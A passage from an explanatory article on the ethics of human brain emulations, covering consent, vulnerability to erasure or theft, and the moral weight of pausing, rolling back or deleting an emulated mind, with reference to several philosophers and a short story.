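Even if the emulation is the same person as the volunteer, the volunteer's consent shouldn't be final. People who take part in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, and an emulation that remembers agreeing to a test may find it worse than expected. The volunteer also couldn't be fully informed, because nobody knows what it is like to have thousands of merged neurons.

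Consent would be even weaker for a generic emulation built from many people's scans. The volunteers could permit the use of their own data, but none could consent on the emulation's behalf. Bradley and Saad point out that asking the emulation for consent doesn't solve the problem, because it can't consent to the process that creates and shapes its ability to consent.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares emulations to very small children, who did not choose to depend on others for their survival. Anyone with access to the computer running them could erase or alter them. Chomanski thinks that protecting emulations depends more on well-designed institutions than on individual developers' ethics, and prefers several competing institutions to one central authority. For example, someone outside the company could have the power to stop a test run.

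### Pausing, rolling back and deleting

An emulation can stop and later continue from the same state without noticing a gap, whereas stopping a person's brain usually kills them. Sandberg argues that death is bad partly because it irreversibly ends experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup would lose only its memories since the backup, which he calls a partial death. This loss would hardly matter if it covered ten seconds, but might be close to dying if it covered ten years.

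*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a short story written as a contract guide, is about an uploaded man who sets the terms for how his copies are used. Users may run a copy slowly, and they should pause and store him if they no longer want him. They need his prior consent to return him to an earlier state, because that amounts to deleting the active copy. Real volunteers would face the same choices.

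The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that people can object to deleting an emulation without deciding whether it is conscious. Aaronson opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. On this view, deleting an emulation's only copy is wrong, while deleting one of several identical copies may not be. But the rule doesn't protect an emulation from torture, which destroys nothing if a backup exists.

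Pausing has problems too. An emulation paused in agony will still be in agony when it resumes, so engineers should repair the saved state or restore an earlier one before restarting it. A thief could copy the saved file and run it in secret. Linssen and Koene imagine criminals torturing an emulation until someone pays a ransom. Someone also has to store the file, perhaps for centuries, and a permanent pause differs little from deletion. Bradley and Saad ask how often a company should make backups and what would stop it from eventually destroying them.

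Linssen and Koene suggest that a suffering emulation could ask its operator to end the run and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. In a faulty emulation, the request might itself be a symptom, like the sudden despair of the woman with the electrodes. A team that receives such a request should pause the run at once, which ends the suffering, and then look for a fault it can repair. If the team repairs one, it can ask the emulation whether it still wants to die.
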